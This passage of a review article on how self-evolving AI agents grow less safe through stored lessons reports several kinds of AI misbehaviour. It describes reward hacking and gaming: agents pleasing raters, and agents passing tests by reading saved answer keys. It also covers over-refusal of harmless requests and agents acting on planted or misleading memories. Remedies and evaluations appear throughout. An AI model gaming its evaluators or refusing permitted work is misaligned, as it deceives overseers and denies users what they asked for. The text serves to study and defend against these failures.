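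Length alone therefore doesn't explain the harm. The researchers also measured how strongly each part of the prompt influenced Qwen3-32B's output, by combining the model's attention weights with gradients. The lessons remained influential in every layer, while the influence of the extra instructions faded in the later layers. However, the extra instructions mostly repeated what the prompt already contained, so they gave the model little new information to use.

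Neither test fully isolates the effect of the lessons' content, because the replacement text also left out ReasoningBank's request to discuss each lesson before acting. In the candle example, the agent answered that request with three reasons why it was well prepared for the task, which may have helped commit it to going ahead. An earlier study led by the same researcher found that ReasoningBank agents performed about as well with irrelevant or garbled lessons as with real ones. Repeating that substitution on dangerous tasks would show whether the harm comes from the advice or from the request to discuss it.

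Agents also behaved less safely when they read more lessons at once. In the household tests, Qwen3-14B did consistently worse with seven or nine lessons than with one or three. In the ReasoningBank paper, an agent completed the most shopping tasks when it read lessons from only one earlier task. The two results come from different models and tasks, but they suggest that reading fewer lessons could improve both safety and performance.

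### Learning to refuse too much

Deployed agents receive some harmful requests along with ordinary ones and can learn from both. Zhao and colleagues simulated this by adding 50 harmful tasks to the harmless ones. They controlled which lessons from those 50 tasks entered the store: those from refusals only, those from tasks the agent carried out, or a mixture.

Lessons from completed harmful tasks made the agent steadily less safe. Its safety can decline without harmful experience, but such experience makes the decline worse. Lessons from refusals, alone or mixed with other lessons, prevented much of the decline, but the agent then completed fewer ordinary tasks.

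The researchers interpret this loss as over-refusal, meaning that the agent turns down harmless requests. That is probably part of it, but the agent retrieves only three lessons at each step, so a lesson about refusing can also displace one that would have helped with the task.

*Membrane* (2026) describes over-refusal in agents that store only examples of attacks or rules for refusing. Without harmless examples for comparison, the agent tends to block harmless requests that resemble an attack. *Membrane* therefore stores each harmful case with a similar harmless one. In the household example, a note not to put a lit candle in a cabinet would be stored with a note that an unlit candle is fine there.

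### In-context reward hacking

The customer service agent learned to please its raters in a way that hurt the business. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking, where feedback at run time, without any training, pushes a model's outputs towards scoring well on a measure and away from what people wanted.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a formal sign of it. Let J(π) be the true average quality of a system's outputs and Ĵ(π) the average score an evaluator gives them. From one round t to the next, the warning sign is

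Ĵ(π_{t+1}) > Ĵ(π_t) while J(π_{t+1}) < J(π_t)

An agent can exploit an evaluator whose errors favour some answers over others, because it can raise its score by producing more of the favoured answers. An evaluator that adds the same constant to every score doesn't create this problem, however generous it is, because the best answer still gets the highest score. An agent has exploited the evaluator if its score rises without its work improving, even if the work doesn't get worse.

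Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested iterative self-refinement on 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, one copy of a model scored the essay from 1 to 10 and wrote feedback, and another copy rewrote it. Three human raters with a background in the humanities then scored each essay using the same criteria.

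With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed there, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising for grammar and punctuation, but human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one round or declined. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but by less, and people rated its later essays as improving.

A third copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier drafts or feedback, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. When the judge and the writer saw different amounts of the history, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was no longer statistically significant, even when one of the two saw more history than before. This suggests that the shared record of drafts and feedback caused most of the gap, although with so few essays the test could have missed a smaller one. A Reflexion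 agent that judges its own attempts could take the same precaution by giving the evaluator only the latest attempt.

A separate 2024 paper, led by Alexander Pan, examined harmful side effects of such loops. In the paper, a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to get more engagement from simulated readers, and the tweets became more toxic. The score measured engagement correctly but did not account for toxicity.

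### Newer models and false feedback

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four smaller models on programming problems with some false feedback. In each of 184 problems, the researchers swapped the expected outputs of two tests, so a correct program would fail both. After each attempt, the model saw one failed test and could revise its program, up to eight times. Hidden tests with correct expected outputs measured the program's real quality.

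All six models got worse as they revised. GPT-5 often broke a correct program after an incorrect test and repaired it after a correct one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse each round, although it improved steadily on the same kind of problem when the tests were correct.

In the bad revisions, the models usually concluded that they had misunderstood the problem and rewrote the program to solve a different one. They seldom inserted a special case just to pass the false test. "Reward hacking" is an odd name for these rewrites, since a model that relies on a false test is mistaken rather than exploiting a loophole. The user still ends up with a program that fits the feedback but doesn't do the job, and the failure is hard to spot because the new program looks like an honest answer to a slightly different question.

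A shortcut can spread further once a system saves it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) is an engineer's account of months spent running systems that automatically rewrote the instructions of agents that reviewed contracts and code. In one case, a model judged whether an agent's explanations matched those of human reviewers. The system added an instruction to open every explanation with stock phrases that the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding problems in contracts.

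In another case, a data error had labelled a contract as compliant even though it lacked the required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, but this counted as a mistake, so the system deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

Repeated rewriting of an essay spoils one essay. A bad instruction saved in an agent's prompt affects every contract it reviews from then on.

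### Reminding the agent that memories aren't rules

The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat their memories as "for reference only" and to decide independently. SE-Agent then wrote harmful code in 13.1% of cases, down from 20.6%, and its refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. In cases with misleading histories, unsafe responses fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

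The remedy is simple enough to be worth using, but it reversed only about a third of the increase in harmful code and just over a quarter of the drop in refusals. These figures also don't show whether the agent relied less on its good lessons.

Outsiders can also plant text that an agent stores and later obeys. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, handle misleading memories of any origin. For 108 questions about subjects such as health, money and privacy, they gave each model a mixture of correct and misleading memories. Each test had three rounds of related questions, and the model's answers were added to its memory. In some runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers.

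The study compared two remedies. The first added safety instructions to the prompt, and the second added a tool for correcting memories and, for these questions, web search. The table shows the average share of unsafe answers across the nine models.

| Agent | First round | Third round | Third round, biased user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading memories, no remedy | 76% | 75% | 86% |
| With safety instructions | 56% | 55% | 70% |
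| With instructions, correction tool and search | 38% | 35% | 50% |

The correction tool helped considerably, but much of the improvement may have come from the web search, which gave the model facts to compare its memories with. Biased praise weakened both remedies. When GPT-5 had the tool, adding a biased user raised the share of unsafe answers in the third round from 22% to 46%.

Harder questions may partly explain the rising rates in the runs with biased users, which Xie and colleagues describe as a gradual decline in safety. The rounds used different questions, and the later ones seem to have been harder. Without memory, Qwen3-32B gave unsafe answers to 51% of the first-round questions and 67% of the third-round ones. It is therefore more informative to compare the same round with and without the biased user, as in the table, than to compare the first round with the third.

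The remedies did much less in 83 cases where agents used tools such as email. In the first round, the average unsafe rate was 76% with no remedy, 72% with safety instructions and 69% with the correction tool. The two models also tested without memory failed about as often as they did with it, so misleading memories probably weren't the main problem. A tool for correcting memories can't do much about an agent that would share private data anyway. With a more elaborate memory system, Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate in the first round even rose from 60% to 74% when the tool was added.

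### Choosing and labelling lessons

In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, agents became less safe when they learned to repeat harmful tasks. A filter that removes harmful lessons would prevent this, but it would let through every lesson in the candle example, because none of them is harmful. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) make it a central point that legitimate information can become unsafe when an agent applies it for longer, more widely or with more authority than its origin justified. A filter therefore needs to check where a lesson will apply as well as what it contains.

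Recording the source and scope of each lesson should help with this. It would address the error in the example of Elena's agent, which turned one approval into a general rule. Xie and colleagues call this the persistent consent fallacy. There is little evidence so far on how much such labels help by themselves. The memories in *MemEvoBench* were labelled with their date and source (a forum post, personal note, past conversation or reference text), and the models still gave unsafe answers to three-quarters of the questions. The benchmark has no comparison without the labels, so they may have helped somewhat, but an agent can still follow advice that is labelled as coming from a forum.

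A program can enforce a lesson's scope label more firmly than a model does. If a lesson about editing photos is labelled "photos", the program can avoid retrieving it when the agent handles payments. The survey makes a related distinction between permission to store information and permission for it to influence an action. Filtering by scope would also make the agent miss some lessons that carry over from one kind of task to another, which are the reason for having a lesson store.

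### Checks on each update

Besides human approval and rollback, a system can check a change before it takes effect. Wahi describes one that splits the work between separate models. One diagnoses failures, another drafts a small change to the agent's instructions, and a third reviews the draft. None of them can apply a change. Let M(p) be 1 if a proposed change p passes a set of fixed checks, T(p) be 1 if the reviewing model approves it, and R(S) be the agent's pass rate with instructions S. The system applies p only if

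M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1

and keeps it only if the pass rate with the change is at least R(S). The fixed checks limit the number of edits and examples, look for instructions to use forbidden tools, and make sure that the agent's output will still have the right format. The reviewing model can't overrule them.

Wahi counts 13 rejected or reversed changes in about 50 rounds. Six had lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Another had replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. That one shouldn't count as a success for the automatic checks because, according to another part of the paper, an automatic gate accepted the change and only a human audit caught it. Wahi ran no comparison without the checks, so their effect on the final agents is unknown.

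These rules wouldn't necessarily have stopped the stock phrases either. The new instructions had a valid format and raised the pass rate, so only the reviewing model could have rejected them. A fixed check applies its measure reliably, but distinguishing real improvements from changes that only raise the score requires a better measure.

One such measure is a test that no honest agent can pass. In one of Wahi's contract tests, the answer key accidentally listed an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Some agents still passed all 47 cases because they had found saved answer keys among their files. Without access to the files, the same agent passed 68.1%. Wahi now includes an impossible case in each set of tests and investigates any perfect score. This takes little effort, but it detects only agents that have seen the answers.

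In *COBALT*, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was first trained on programming tasks without false test results. This increased the number of its revisions that a judge classed as reward hacking from 229 to 855. Teaching a model to learn from feedback seems to make it more likely to accept bad feedback too. Chen and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on false test results, which also changes the weights. This reduced the Qwen model's count to 85, and that of another model of the same size from 196 to 119. The Qwen model scored slightly lower on a separate programming benchmark, apparently because it had also become slower to accept correct feedback.

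### Testing safety more than once

An agent that was safe at launch may not be safe after serving 60 customers, so a single test isn't enough. Some evaluators have begun to account for this. For example, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) compares models' unsafe responses with and without memory misevolution.

If an agent fails 1% of the time, a test of ten independent cases has only about a 10% chance of revealing the failure, and it takes about 300 cases to have a 95% chance. A short daily test is therefore good at catching a collapse like the one in customer service but likely to miss a small, steady decline. The early rise in the ReasoningBank experiments is a reason to test most often when an agent has just begun to learn.

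The tester also needs a no-memory baseline, as in *MemEvoBench*, to find out whether memory is responsible for a failure.

### From laboratory tests to deployed agents

The benchmarks consist of dangerous cases, which are rare in most people's work, so these percentages are not the chance that a deployed agent will do harm on a given day. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, an increase from 37% to 50% means going from 37 to 50 harmful actions per 100,000 requests. That increase is serious for an agent with millions of users, though a single owner might never notice it.

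Deployed agents may also have protections that the test agents lacked, such as a program that blocks certain payments whatever the model decides. The models in the experiments on harmless lessons are from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may be better at ignoring an irrelevant lesson. But deployed agents could also be less safe than the test agents, because real users reward convenient answers and an agent can learn from them for months, far longer than the longest run by Zhao and colleagues, which had about 800 tasks.

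The survey by Chen and colleagues finds much more work on keeping bad information out of an agent's memory and blocking its immediate effects than on repairing the agent afterwards. Blocking an improper refund, for example, leaves the lesson that prompted it in memory, along with any lessons the agent has derived from it. To test a repair properly, researchers would need to remove all of these lessons, let the agent resume serving customers and collecting ratings, and check some weeks later whether it has started issuing improper refunds again.
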